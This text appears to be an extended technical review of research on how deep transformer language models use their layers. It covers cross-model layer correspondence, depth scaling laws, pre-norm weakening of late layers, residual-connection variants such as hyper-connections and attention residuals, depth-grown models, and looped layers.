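Csordás and colleagues tested for composition by predicting the states of a deep model from those of a shallower one. They used two Qwen 2.5 models that share a tokenizer, one with 1.5 billion parameters and 28 layers and one with 14 billion and 48 layers. For each of the 1,344 pairs of layers, they trained a linear map $f$ from layer $k$ of the small model to layer $l$ of the large one and measured its relative error:

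$$\frac{\lVert h_l^{14B} - f(h_k^{1.5B})\rVert}{\lVert h_l^{14B}\rVert}$$

Csordás and colleagues reasoned that if the large model performed new computations, these should be hard to predict, and the number of predictable layers should be close to 28. Instead, layers at the same relative depth matched best. For example, the middle of the small model corresponds to the middle of the large one rather than to its 14th layer. The researchers conclude that the large model is more likely a "stretched out" version of the small one.

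Other pairs of models show the same pattern. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared 24 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They ran 2,048 web texts through each model and, at every layer, found the ten texts whose states were closest to each text's. They then counted how many of these neighbours two layers shared. For an article about ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B shared seven of their ten neighbours, compared with about 0.05 expected by chance. Layers 10 and 30 of the same Llama model shared none. In every pair of models, layers at corresponding depths matched best, by a statistically significant margin.

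The diagonal pattern is good evidence against the idea that a deep model repeats a shallow model's steps and then adds more. It is weaker evidence against new steps in general, because a deeper model could insert them between the old ones and still show the pattern. A new result that matters for only a few tokens would also barely change the average prediction error. The pattern doesn't distinguish finer steps from averaging, although the change in neighbours from layer to layer makes it unlikely that the whole stack averages a single estimate.

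### How updates change with depth

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* tries to distinguish between the three accounts by measuring the angle between successive states on about 2 million tokens of web text. In the 24-layer Pythia 410M, the first and last layers turned the state by close to 90 degrees, while most middle layers turned it by roughly 26 degrees.

The team expected that if the model used composition, the hidden states of simple inputs would stop changing early. This happened for only 0.4% of tokens, and those the team checked were the first tokens of documents. Many models give first tokens very large hidden states, so these tokens are probably weak evidence about how easy and hard inputs differ. The hidden states of the other 99.6% changed by similar amounts throughout the middle layers.

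Across the Pythia models, the average angle by which each middle layer turned the state was roughly inversely proportional to depth. By this rule, each middle layer in a 48-layer version of Pythia 410M would turn the state by about 13 degrees. Qwen 2.5 and OPT models showed much the same pattern. Both finer steps and averaging would produce this inverse relationship, but neighbouring updates were only weakly correlated, which is evidence against the state following a smooth path.

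Weak correlation is awkward for averaging too. In the formula above, the cosine between two updates is on average about

$$\frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{\lVert v\rVert^2+\sigma^2}$$

A cosine of 0.1 means that $\sigma^2$ is nine times $\lVert v\rVert^2$, so the error remaining after 24 layers is $\sqrt{9/24}$, or 61%, of the length of $v$. At a cosine of 0.02, the error is 1.4 times as long as $v$. If neighbouring updates are almost perpendicular, either the average is still mostly noise or the layers are writing different things, as layers that compose would.

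### A loss formula with a separate term for depth

The same team then looked at the loss. Standard scaling laws predict it from the total number of parameters and the amount of training data. The team split the parameter term into one for width $w$ (the length of the state vector) and one for depth:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_0 + \frac{c_w}{w^{\alpha_w}} + \frac{c_L}{L^{\alpha_L}} + \frac{c_D}{D^{\alpha_D}}$$

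Here $D$ is the number of training tokens and $\mathcal{L}_0$ is the loss that no model can avoid because text is partly unpredictable. They fitted the formula to 203 data points that other researchers had reconstructed from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, after dropping the 40 points with the highest loss, most of which came from early in training. The fitted exponents were $0.98 \pm 0.08$ for width, $1.2 \pm 0.3$ for depth and $0.30 \pm 0.01$ for data.

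The depth exponent is consistent with the value of 1 that averaging predicts, and is about 2.7 and 6 standard errors from the values of 2 and 3 that finer steps predict. When the unusual first and last layers were left out of the count, making the depth $L-2$, the exponent was $1.1 \pm 0.2$. The formula's average error on held-out data was only 0.4%. The uncertainty in the exponent is harder to judge, because refitting to 200 random resamples gave $1.01 \pm 0.02$, a much narrower range around a different value.

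If the exponent is 1, doubling the number of layers halves the depth term and leaves the others alone. Suppose a 40-layer model has a loss of 2.20, of which 1.70 is unavoidable, 0.10 comes from width, 0.10 from depth and 0.30 from data:

| Layers | Depth term | Total loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.100 | 2.200 | 9.0 |
| 80 | 0.050 | 2.150 | 8.6 |
| 160 | 0.025 | 2.125 | 8.4 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.100 | 8.2 |

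The first 40 additional layers lower the loss by 0.05, and the next 80 lower it by half as much. The lay summary of *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* compares such a model to a committee of similar experts who vote, rather than a chain of specialists.

### Students that copy a deeper teacher

The team trained small residual student networks to imitate a random 128-layer teacher network, to find out which kinds of computation produce an exponent of 1. The students had 6 to 48 layers, each with an MLP but no attention. One type of teacher used the same weights in every layer, so its states followed a smooth path. The other had independent weights in each layer, which made the path more like a random walk.

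With independent weights, the students' loss fell roughly as $1/L$. As in the language models, their updates were even across layers, smaller in deeper networks and nearly perpendicular to those of neighbouring layers. With shared weights, the exponent rose from about 1 early in training to about 3 by the end, as the theory of finer steps predicts for independent errors.

In a further test, the students' layers first estimated the state halfway through each step, to follow curves more accurately. This raised the exponent to about 4 for the smooth teacher but left it near 1 for the random one, because a better stepping method helps only if there is a smooth path to follow.

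The experiments support averaging, but they don't exclude finer steps in real models. When the smooth teacher put most of its probability on a few outputs, the students learned slowly and their exponent stayed close to 1. Next-word predictions in language are often this concentrated, such as "City" after "New York". The team sets this case aside because it wants to explain fully trained models, but real models usually stop training while their loss is still falling. The angles between neighbouring updates can't distinguish the two explanations either, since these updates were far from parallel even in students of the smooth teacher.

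No teacher modeled composition, such as looking up a fact and then using the result. All students had the same width, so the 48-layer students had about eight times as many neurons as the 6-layer ones. Part of the deeper students' advantage could come from having more neurons rather than from having them in sequence.

### Rare steps and groups of layers

The largest gap in the case for averaging is that the formula describes average loss, so a model could gain an important ability without visibly affecting the fit. Suppose one token in 1,000 needs another serial step, and a deeper model that can take it lowers the loss on that token from 5 to 0.5. The average loss falls by 0.0045. In the 40-layer example, this is less than a tenth of the gain from doubling the layers and about half the typical error of the fitted formula.

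The team also proposed the formula itself on the basis of earlier findings and theory rather than deriving it from first principles, and accepts that other mechanisms could produce the same curve. Composition could do so if the share of tokens that need more than $L$ steps happened to be proportional to $1/L$, because the loss from limited depth would then be proportional to $1/L$ too. *The Depth Delusion* (2026) fits a different law, in which layers beyond a critical depth make a model of a given width worse. The additive formula can't represent this effect.

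The team rejects only a strong form of composition, in which each additional layer handles a new level of abstraction. It leaves open the possibility that layers form groups with different functions and that the layers within each group average. A deeper model would then have larger groups rather than more groups.

To illustrate, the team gave Pythia 12B the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", added noise to the embeddings of the landmark's name, and restored one internal state at a time. The probability of "Seattle" recovered when they restored a state at the name in an earlier group of layers, or at "downtown" in a later group. In published results for three other models, similar groups cover a roughly constant share of the depth.

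This is thin evidence for averaging within groups, since it comes from one prompt, and five smaller Pythia models gave "Seattle" almost no probability even without noise. Restoring a state also restores everything that earlier layers added to it. Restoration can therefore succeed at several layers even if the model computed the result only once and the stream preserved it.

### Controlled tests of depth

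Researchers have tested whether depth helps with tasks that need several steps by training models of different depths on them. The older experiments kept the number of parameters roughly constant, because adding layers at a fixed width also adds parameters.

Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models*, trained models with 41, 134 and 374 million parameters and made the MLPs narrower as they added layers. The models predicted text best with 5, 12 and 24 layers respectively, though the first few layers brought most of the gain. They then fine-tuned the models on tasks that combine familiar words or structures in new ways. Deeper models did better, even at equal perplexity, but on three of the four tasks accuracy levelled off after two to six layers.

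In the two tasks where Petty and colleagues distinguished between kinds of novelty, depth helped mainly with familiar words in new roles, such as "hedgehog" as an object when training had shown it only as a subject. Even the deepest models failed on new structures, such as more deeply nested clauses. The study found that depth helps but that the benefit soon runs out, although Csordás and colleagues cite it as finding that depth does not help.

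Mathematics showed a larger benefit. For a 2024 instalment of *Physics of Language Models*, researchers trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on artificial word problems in which some quantities depend on others. The models wrote out their solutions. The table gives their average accuracy, including on problems longer than any in training:

| Layers | Smaller models | Models about twice as large |
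|---|---|---|
| 4 | 72.2% | 68.6% |
| 8 | 90.3% | 91.3% |
| 12 | 91.9% | 92.1% |
| 16 | 92.5% | 95.0% |
| 20 | 94.0% | 94.7% |

Doubling the size of the 4-layer model did not help, but going from 4 to 8 layers did. On one set of the longest problems, which had 32 operations, the larger 4-layer model solved 27% and the smaller 20-layer model solved 87%.

Although the solutions were written out, the models first had to work out which quantities they needed. Probing showed that shallow layers identified quantities close to the question in the chain of dependencies, while deeper layers also identified more distant ones, which looks like composition. The researchers add that a model could need less depth if it also wrote out this planning, and that one layer may perform more than one step. They also note that mathematics is such a small part of ordinary training data that perplexity may not reveal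 the benefit of depth.

The number of steps that another layer adds depends on the task. In *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024), small models with two to six layers learned to follow chains of links within a sequence of letters. Each additional layer roughly doubled the longest chain they could learn. All the links are in the prompt, so a model can combine them in pairs, as it could with links between family members.

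*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that depth proportional to the logarithm of the input length is enough to decide whether two points in a graph are connected, or to track the order of five cups through a series of swaps. Under standard conjectures in complexity theory, transformers with a fixed number of layers can't solve these problems at every length unless their width grows faster than any polynomial in the input length. By the paper's construction, 32 layers are enough to decide connectivity in graphs of up to 128 points, and 80 layers are enough for up to 2.1 billion. In its experiments on tracking tasks, the depth that models needed also grew logarithmically.

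Facts stored in the weights are harder to combine in pairs. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained 12-layer models on invented facts about 500 people and on questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?", which the models had to answer directly. The team tested where a model trained on four-hop questions used each intermediate person by replacing its state with one from a question in which only that person differed. Replacing the first person mattered most in the first layer, the second mainly in layers 2 and 3, and the third and fourth in successively deeper layers. This is direct evidence that the model composes facts, with later hops in later layers.

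Yao and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the number of layers for $k$ hops, assuming that attention does not depend on the person in the question:

$$L \ge \frac{k}{8\,p\,d\,H}$$

where $p$ is the number of bits per value, $d$ the width and $H$ the number of attention heads. The bound grows linearly with $k$, but it is very loose. With 16-bit values and the dimensions of their model ($d = 768$, $H = 12$), it requires one layer per 1.2 million hops. The interventions are therefore much stronger evidence than the theorem that these models need more layers for more hops.

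In these experiments, depth did not prevent the models from learning longer chains. The same 12-layer design needed about ten times as many training questions for three hops as for two, and about 100 times as many for four. With 50 times as many, it answered only 6% of new four-hop questions correctly. When Yao and colleagues introduced two-hop questions first, then three-hop and four-hop ones, five times as many four-hop questions were enough.

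## Why depth goes underused, and designs that change it

Small transformers can learn to look up four facts in successive layers, yet large pretrained models seem to use much of their depth for small corrections. Researchers have proposed three causes. The architecture may weaken late layers regardless of what the model learns. The training objective may reward something other than long computations, because a model has to predict every token, including tokens that can't be worked out. Or the training data may seldom require more steps, in which case a model's light use of its late layers reflects the data it was trained on.

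To separate these causes, researchers have to change one and keep the others fixed. If the architecture is responsible, connecting the layers differently should make added depth more useful on the same text. If the objective is responsible, the model should make better use of its depth when it isn't trained on unpredictable tokens. If the data are responsible, a standard model trained on problems with many steps should use more of its layers.

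### How pre-norm weakens late layers

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, blame the pre-norm design. In its simplest form, the argument has four steps:

1. Every sublayer normalises its input, so at the start of training its output has about the same length, say 1, wherever it sits in the stack.
2. These outputs add up in a stream that nothing normalises. If they point in unrelated directions, their squared lengths add, and the stream is about $\sqrt{l}$ long after $l$ updates.
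3. The next sublayer divides the stream by this length. If an earlier layer changes the stream by a small vector $\delta$, the normalised input changes by only about $\delta/\sqrt{l}$.
4. The sublayer's response to the change shrinks by the same factor.

In terms of derivatives,

$$\frac{\partial h_{l+1}}{\partial h_l} = I + J_l, \qquad \lVert J_l\rVert \propto \frac{1}{\sqrt{l}}$$

As depth increases, the derivative of a layer's output with respect to its input approaches the identity $I$, because the sublayer's output responds less and less to changes in that input. After 64 updates, this response is an eighth as large as it was at the bottom of the stack. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) points out that, to overwrite the residual stream at that point, a sublayer would need an output about eight times as long as a typical one.

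This account fits the finding that the late layers of Llama 3.1 70B matter for the output but depend little on one another. It does not explain why the size of that model's updates drops sharply around the middle. Training can also counteract the effect by enlarging the weights of later layers, although Csordás and colleagues note that most models are trained with weight decay, which discourages large weights.

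The best evidence for the account comes from two models with 130 million parameters that Sun and colleagues trained, which differed only in where they normalised. One used pre-norm. The other used post-norm, the original transformer design, which normalises the stream itself after each addition and so stops it from growing. In the pre-norm model, removing almost any layer after the first did little harm. In the post-norm model, the early layers were dispensable but the deep ones mattered. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) reports that, among pre-norm models of the same width, those with more layers have higher variance at the top and use their layers less well.

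How close to the identity the layers come is less clear. Sun and colleagues prove that the variance $\sigma_l^2$ of the stream grows at least linearly and at most exponentially with depth. Their most striking conclusion, that very deep layers do almost nothing, requires exponential growth. But their formula for the variance, taken as an equation, gives

$$\sigma_{l+1}^2 = \sigma_l^2 + \sigma_l$$

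which leads to a variance of about $l^2/4$. That is faster than the $l$ of the simple argument but far from exponential.

Switching to post-norm makes deep models hard to train. Everett (2026), in *Transforming Rank*, explains why by measuring the effective rank of the derivative of the network's output with respect to its input. This rank is roughly the number of independent directions in which a change of input can still affect the output. Each block loses some of these directions, and the skip connection around it restores them. In post-norm networks, the blocks stay strong relative to the skip connections at every depth, so the rank collapses. In pre-norm networks, the blocks weaken with depth and the rank levels off.

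Everett then trained networks of different depths to classify small images. Accuracy dropped towards chance in networks whose rank had fallen to 1–2% of the width before training. The pre-norm networks could be trained at every depth tested, so the property that makes them trainable also makes their deep layers less effective. These measurements come from feed-forward networks, mostly before training, so they explain the state in which training starts but not what a trained language model does.

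### Scaling by depth

The remedy that Sun and colleagues propose is to multiply the normalised input of layer $l$ by $1/\sqrt{l}$:

$$h_l = h_{l-1} + F_l\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{l}}\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_{l-1})\right)$$

In their 130-million-parameter model, this LayerNorm scaling cut the variance at the last layer from 175 to about 25. It lowered the perplexity of a 1-billion-parameter model from 17.0 to 15.7, and the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model from 2.69 to 2.50. Removing a deep layer also did more harm than it did without the scaling, which they take as a sign that deep layers contribute more.

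It is odd that shrinking the input of deep layers should make them more useful, because at the start of training it brings them closer to the identity. Suppose a layer's output is proportional to its input. The squared lengths of the updates are then $1, \tfrac12, \tfrac13$ and so on. After 64 layers they add up to 4.7, which gives the residual stream a length of 2.2. The next update has a length of 0.12, or 6% of the stream, compared with 12% without the scaling. Any improvement in the use of deep layers therefore has to develop during training.

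Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) did not find that improvement in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*. They trained several versions of a 24-layer model with 1.7 billion parameters. The version with LayerNorm scaling had a lower depth score than the standard one, meaning that it relied less on late layers, and its predictions came close to their final form in earlier layers. Its loss was 1.97, against 1.96 for the standard model.

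Longer training may explain why the improvement in loss disappeared. The 7-billion-parameter model was trained on 20 billion tokens, or about three per parameter, while Kapl and colleagues trained theirs on 400 billion, or more than 200 per parameter. Scaling by depth may mainly help a model learn faster early in training.

### Uneven gradients

Ahmad, Cao and Yun (2026), in *CascadeFormer*, look for the cause in the training signal. In a residual network with $N$ blocks, the gradient that reaches the input of block $l$ is

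$$g_l = g_N + \sum_{k=l}^{N-1} J_k^{\top}\, g_{k+1}$$

with one term for the direct route from the output and one for each block from $l$ upwards. In a 16-layer model, the first layer's gradient combines 17 terms and the last layer's only two. Ahmad and colleagues propose that late layers learn less because their gradient is less varied, and not simply because it is smaller.

In a 16-layer language model with 1.2 billion parameters, gradient size fell roughly linearly with depth. Layers that received larger gradients during training tended to be more important afterwards, with a rank correlation of 0.62. Rescaling the gradients to be equally large in every layer made late layers less important. But repeating the last four layers of an 8-layer model two, three, three and five times respectively, with shared weights, made them more important.

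Both results have other explanations. Most language models are trained with Adam-type optimisers, which already adjust the step size for each weight, so enlarging a layer's gradient may change little. A layer that runs five times also adds five updates to the stream. If skipping it removes all five, that will do more damage than skipping a layer that runs once, whether or not its gradient was more varied. Ahmad and colleagues counted gradient terms but left measuring how much they differed to later work.

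They also tried working with the asymmetry instead of removing it. Their CascadeFormer gives later layers fewer attention heads. It matched the perplexity (17.84) of a standard 15-layer model trained with about the same compute, and its forward pass took 8.6% less time. Late layers in a standard model evidently don't need all their attention heads.

### DepthBench: the same parameters in more layers

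In *DEPTHBENCH*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a better architecture helps models benefit from more depth. They kept every model at about 400 million parameters and varied the shape from 16 layers with a width of 1,216 to 70 layers with a width of 640. They trained each model on 8 billion tokens of educational web text, using the best learning rate for its design.

They compared ten designs:

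- Standard pre-norm.
- Four that change the normalisation: LayerNorm scaling, Sandwich-LN (which also normalises each sublayer's output), and DeepNorm and KEEL (two forms of post-norm that enlarge the stream before each addition).
- Two with several residual streams: hyper-connections and a more constrained version, mHC.
- Three that give a layer direct access to earlier ones: full attention residuals, a cheaper block version, and MoDA, whose attention also covers what earlier layers stored for the same token.

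In a pre-norm model, every sublayer receives the plain sum of all earlier outputs. After 64 unrelated updates of equal size, any one of them makes up only 1/64 of the stream's squared length, and a later layer cannot turn the others down. Attention residuals replace the sum with a weighted average. If $v_0$ is the embedding and $v_i$ the output of sublayer $i$, sublayer $l$ receives

$$\sum_{i=0}^{l-1} a_{li}\,v_i, \qquad a_{li} = \frac{\exp\big(w_l\cdot \mathrm{Norm}(v_i)\big)}{\sum_{j}\exp\big(w_l\cdot \mathrm{Norm}(v_j)\big)}$$

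where $w_l$ is a learned vector. The weights depend on the token, so a layer near the top can take half its input from a single early sublayer at one token and from a different one at the next.

Hyper-connections keep four streams side by side, as the columns of a matrix $H$. Each sublayer reads a weighted mix of them, adds its output to each stream with a separate weight, and lets the streams exchange content:

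$$H_l = H_{l-1}A_l + F_l\big(\mathrm{Norm}(H_{l-1}\alpha_l)\big)\,\beta_l^{\top}$$

The vector $\alpha_l$ holds the reading weights, $\beta_l$ holds the writing weights, and the $4\times4$ matrix $A_l$ mixes the streams. A result can stay in one stream while other layers write to the rest. Both designs add at most 0.3 million parameters to a 24-layer model, too few for the added size to explain their results.

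The table gives the validation loss for three of the designs:

| Design | 16 layers | 32 layers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | 2.759 | 2.782 | +0.023 |
| Full attention residuals | 2.751 | 2.718 | −0.033 |
| Hyper-connections | 2.729 | 2.699 | −0.030 |

Doubling the layers worsened the pre-norm model's perplexity by about 2% and improved that of the other two by about 3%. Full attention residuals and hyper-connections kept improving up to 70 layers. The designs that change only the normalisation did best at shallow or intermediate depths, as did MoDA, despite its 48 million extra parameters.

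Narrow models have smaller embedding tables, which leaves more of the 400 million parameters for the layers. To remove this advantage, Wang and colleagues ran a second comparison with about 300 million parameters in the layers alone. The deep versions of both designs still improved, although their total size fell. They also predicted text about science and mathematics better.

These results are the strongest evidence that architecture is a cause of underused depth. The objective and the text stayed the same, and whether trading width for depth helped depended only on how the layers were connected. The results are also evidence against the claim that more layers never help on ordinary text, though the gains are small.

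The added layers in the pre-norm model may still have been useful. Going from 16 to 32 layers reduced the width from 1,216 to 896, and the narrower width may have hurt slightly more than the extra layers helped. *LayerRoPE* (2026) tested models with up to 512 layers and found that pre-norm improved up to 256 layers and got worse at 512, while LayerNorm scaling got worse beyond 96.

### What changes inside the layers

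Wang and colleagues looked for signs that the late layers of the better designs depend more on one another. They repeated the layer-skipping test of Csordás and colleagues, and they also swapped pairs of layers and measured the change in loss. Because the first layers matter in every design, they counted only pairs in the last three quarters of the stack:

| 32-layer model | Later update changes by more than 45% after a skip | Loss changes by more than 15% after a swap |
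|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | 1% of pairs | 8% of pairs |
| Hyper-connections | 7% | 35% |
| Full attention residuals | 16% | 46% |

The late layers thus depend more on earlier ones and are harder to reorder. Some of the difference may come from the connections themselves, even if the layers compute nothing new. In attention residuals, the weights add up to 1, so removing one output can raise the weights of all the others. Swapping layers also puts their reading weights in positions where they weren't trained.

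Removing single layers gave different results. On a set of easy science questions, the hyper-connection model behaved much like the pre-norm one. Only the first layer was crucial, and removing most later ones did modest harm. The model with full attention residuals depended on more of its layers, including the last.

The designs also differ in how predictions form across layers. Measured with the logit lens, the pre-norm model's prediction moved steadily closer to its final one. The model with hyper-connections converged just as smoothly, but its early predictions were further from the final one. In the model with full attention residuals, the distance to the final prediction rose and fell across layers, as one might expect if each layer builds its input anew from earlier layers' outputs.

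None of these measures shows that the deep models reason in longer chains. A lower loss could also come from finer steps or from averaging, the alternatives that *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* considers. To settle this, someone would have to trace multi-hop questions through the models' layers.

### Cheaper variants, larger models and costs

Full attention residuals must store the output of every sublayer. The block version saves memory by summing the outputs within each of eight blocks and storing only the eight sums. Its best loss was 2.715, with 20 layers, and its loss rose to 2.730 with 32. This is a reasonable result for a fixed budget, since 2.715 is slightly better than the loss of full attention residuals with 32 layers.

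The block version probably stops gaining because the first layers in its first block hardly build on one another. Until the model has saved a block, each layer can read only the embedding and the running sum of the current block. The trained models gave the running sum almost no weight, so the first layers kept reading the embedding. There were two such layers in the 16-layer model and eight in the 32-layer one, a quarter of its depth.

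The constrained hyper-connections, mHC, did best with 24 layers. To make training more stable, their developers required each row and column of every mixing matrix to add up to 1. Repeated mixing under this constraint tends to make the streams alike. If two streams each keep 90% of their content and receive 10% of the other's, every mixing step shrinks the difference between them to 80% of its previous size, leaving 11% after ten steps and 1% after twenty. In the trained models, the combined mixing of all layers had an effective rank of 1.4–1.7 out of a possible 4, compared with 2.5–2.8 for ordinary hyper-connections. Wang and colleagues argue that later layers can then no longer use the streams to separate earlier results.

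At 1.6 billion parameters, models with full attention residuals still improved when deepened from 28 to 54 layers, but models with hyper-connections showed no clear gain. One hyper-connection run with 500 million parameters had also failed when its gradients exploded. Wang and colleagues suspect that hyper-connections need a more carefully chosen learning rate at each size. This is plausible, since they did not search for the best rate at this scale. The frontier models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 use related designs, but the evidence that ordinary hyper-connections help models benefit from more layers comes from much smaller models.

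Deeper models also need more compute and memory at the same parameter count. Going from 16 to 70 layers raised the compute needed to process a 4,096-token text by almost half, from about 3.0 to 4.4 trillion operations, and more than doubled the memory for stored attention data. GPU time rose faster than the operation count because narrow layers use the hardware less efficiently and have to run one after another. Full attention residuals needed the most memory, and hyper-connections needed the most GPU time. For these reasons alone, a developer might prefer a shallow model with a slightly higher loss.

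### What the model has to predict

In next-token training, a model learns to predict questions as well as answers. Almost any number could follow "What is 7 +", so the best prediction spreads probability widely, while the number after "7 + 5 =" can be calculated. Csordás and colleagues suspected that modelling the unpredictable questions takes up layers that could otherwise work on the answer.

They tested this on arithmetic problems with two kinds of model, each with 244 million parameters. One was a standard transformer. The other, MoEUT, is a universal transformer, which applies the same layers repeatedly, so that a skill learned for an early step is also available for a later one. It also has many small sets of weights, called experts, and activates only some of them for each token. The team trained each kind once on questions and answers and once on answers alone. The table gives accuracy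 on multiplication and division problems longer than those in training:

| Model | Trained to predict questions and answers | Trained to predict answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 41% | 48% |
| MoEUT | 36% | 63% |

Leaving out the questions helped both models, but MoEUT gained 27 points while the standard transformer gained only seven. Sharing layers improved accuracy only when the objective also changed.

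In the residual erasure test, models trained only on answers used more of their layers on the answer, and MoEUT used more than the standard transformer under either training objective. But Csordás and colleagues looked at only four examples and judged the plots by eye. The experiment supports the idea that the training objective is partly why depth goes underused, but it doesn't show how much the objective contributes. Training only on answers would also be hard to apply to web text, where nobody has marked which tokens follow from a calculation.

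The same experiment gives some support to the third cause, the data. All the models trained from scratch on arithmetic used deeper layers for later steps, including the standard transformer trained to predict the questions. The Llama and Qwen models, which also predict every token, did not. The obvious difference is that working through several steps helps with nearly every arithmetic problem but rarely with ordinary text. But the models also differ in size, and the arithmetic models learned only one kind of problem.

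Csordás and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic and found no clear effect on its use of depth, even when they counted only errors in the answers. This suggests that the training data are not all that matters. Fine-tuning may do little to replace a way of doing arithmetic that a model has already learned.

### Growing a model in depth

How a model reaches its final depth also matters. Kapl and colleagues compared models trained at full depth from the start with models that grew during training. A grown model begins with four layers. After some training, the developers insert a copy of four middle layers, train again, and repeat until the model reaches full depth. The copies start out identical but can develop differently. The existing method, MIDAS, always copies a whole earlier block, while the team's own method, LIDAS, copies the layers around the exact middle.

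The results for the 1.7-billion-parameter model are:

| Training method | Validation loss | Mathematical word problems | Simple reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full depth from the start | 1.96 | 13.8% | 34.8% |
| Full depth with LayerNorm scaling | 1.97 | 11.0% | 44.4% |
| Grown with MIDAS | 1.97 | 16.1% | 40.9% |
| Grown with LIDAS | 1.96 | 18.6% | 47.3% |

Growing the model also made training about 29% faster, because the early stages ran fewer layers.

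The grown models used their late layers more by several measures. They had higher depth scores, and their predictions stayed different from the final one through more layers. On a task that required tracking the values of variables, the standard model came close to its final accuracy by layer 18 of 24, while the grown ones kept improving up to the last layer. However, better scores need not come from greater depth use. LayerNorm scaling raised scores on the simple reasoning tasks by almost ten points even though the model relied less on its late layers.

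All of the models in the table are pre-norm transformers trained to predict the same kind of text. The architecture, objective and data therefore allow more than one solution, and the course of training influences which one a model reaches. This weakens the case that pre-norm alone limits late layers to small corrections. The models' losses are also nearly equal, so the objective does little to favor a model that uses its late layers over one that does not.

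Internally, the grown models somewhat resemble loops. Swapping whole blocks of four middle layers did them relatively little harm but quickly damaged the standard model. Reversing the layers within a block did more harm than swapping blocks. Each position in a block also has its own role. Skipping the second layer disturbed later computation most, the third drew directly on almost all earlier layers, and attention contributed most in the fourth. The middle of a grown model thus repeats a short cycle of work, whereas a model is supposed to go through the four stages of inference only once.

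### Running layers again

Looping gives a model more serial steps without adding weights. The simplest version repeats some middle layers of a finished model with no further training. This usually makes the model worse if the layers are badly chosen. *There Is No Free Loop* (Sukthanker and Cameron, 2026) reports that earlier work on nine architectures found the best place to loop was 45–60% of the way up the stack. Sukthanker and Cameron repeated nine of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers. Its score rose from 89.4% to 91.4% on GSM8K and from 76.0% to 76.6% on a harder set of mathematics problems, but neither gain was statistically significant.

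Models trained further after pretraining tend to be overconfident, and many loops lower perplexity only by spreading the probabilities more evenly. Since a lower perplexity therefore doesn't prove that a loop helps, Sukthanker and Cameron corrected for confidence before comparing loops.

Models that loop from the start of pretraining do better. Models trained this way on 0.8 to 7.7 trillion tokens improve with more passes through the loop, within the range of passes used in training, and the most heavily trained compete with ordinary models several times their size. Developers have also converted finished models into looped ones, but this took tens of billions of training tokens. One such model, with 1.7 billion parameters, beat a version given the same additional training without a loop but trailed a larger ordinary model.

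A loop makes every token more expensive. If it repeats $m$ of a model's $N$ layers once, the cost per token rises by a factor of

$$c = \frac{N+m}{N}$$

or 1.25 for eight repeated layers out of 32. Sukthanker and Cameron, who work at Microsoft, ask two things of a loop. It should beat the same model with the same training but no loop, and it should also beat the best use of the same compute without a loop, such as longer answers. They added loops while fine-tuning Qwen3.5 models on worked solutions and averaged the scores on two sets of mathematics problems:

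| Model | Without loop | With loop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 44.2% | 48.3% |
| 4B | 82.7% | 82.3% |
| 9B | 86.5% | 85.9% |

Only the smallest model, the 0.8B one, gained from the loop. Part of its gain came from finishing answers that would otherwise have run on until they hit the length limit. Making the model stop reasoning shortly before the limit fixes that problem without a loop, and doing so raised the unlooped model's score from 44% to 54%. When both versions used this rule, the looped one still scored higher at equal compute, 57.3% to 54.8%, so the loop did more than help the model finish its answers.

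The larger models did not improve, although the tests were hard enough to leave room for gains. On competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, the 4B model solved fewer than half the problems, and the 9B model scored 6 to 13 points higher than the 4B. Longer fine-tuning with a loop left the 4B model's average unchanged at 59.7% and lowered the 9B model's from 67.6% to 66.3%, a difference within chance. Evidently, room for more serial steps was not enough to improve the models. They had at most half a billion tokens to learn to use the loop, about a hundredth of what successful conversions have taken.
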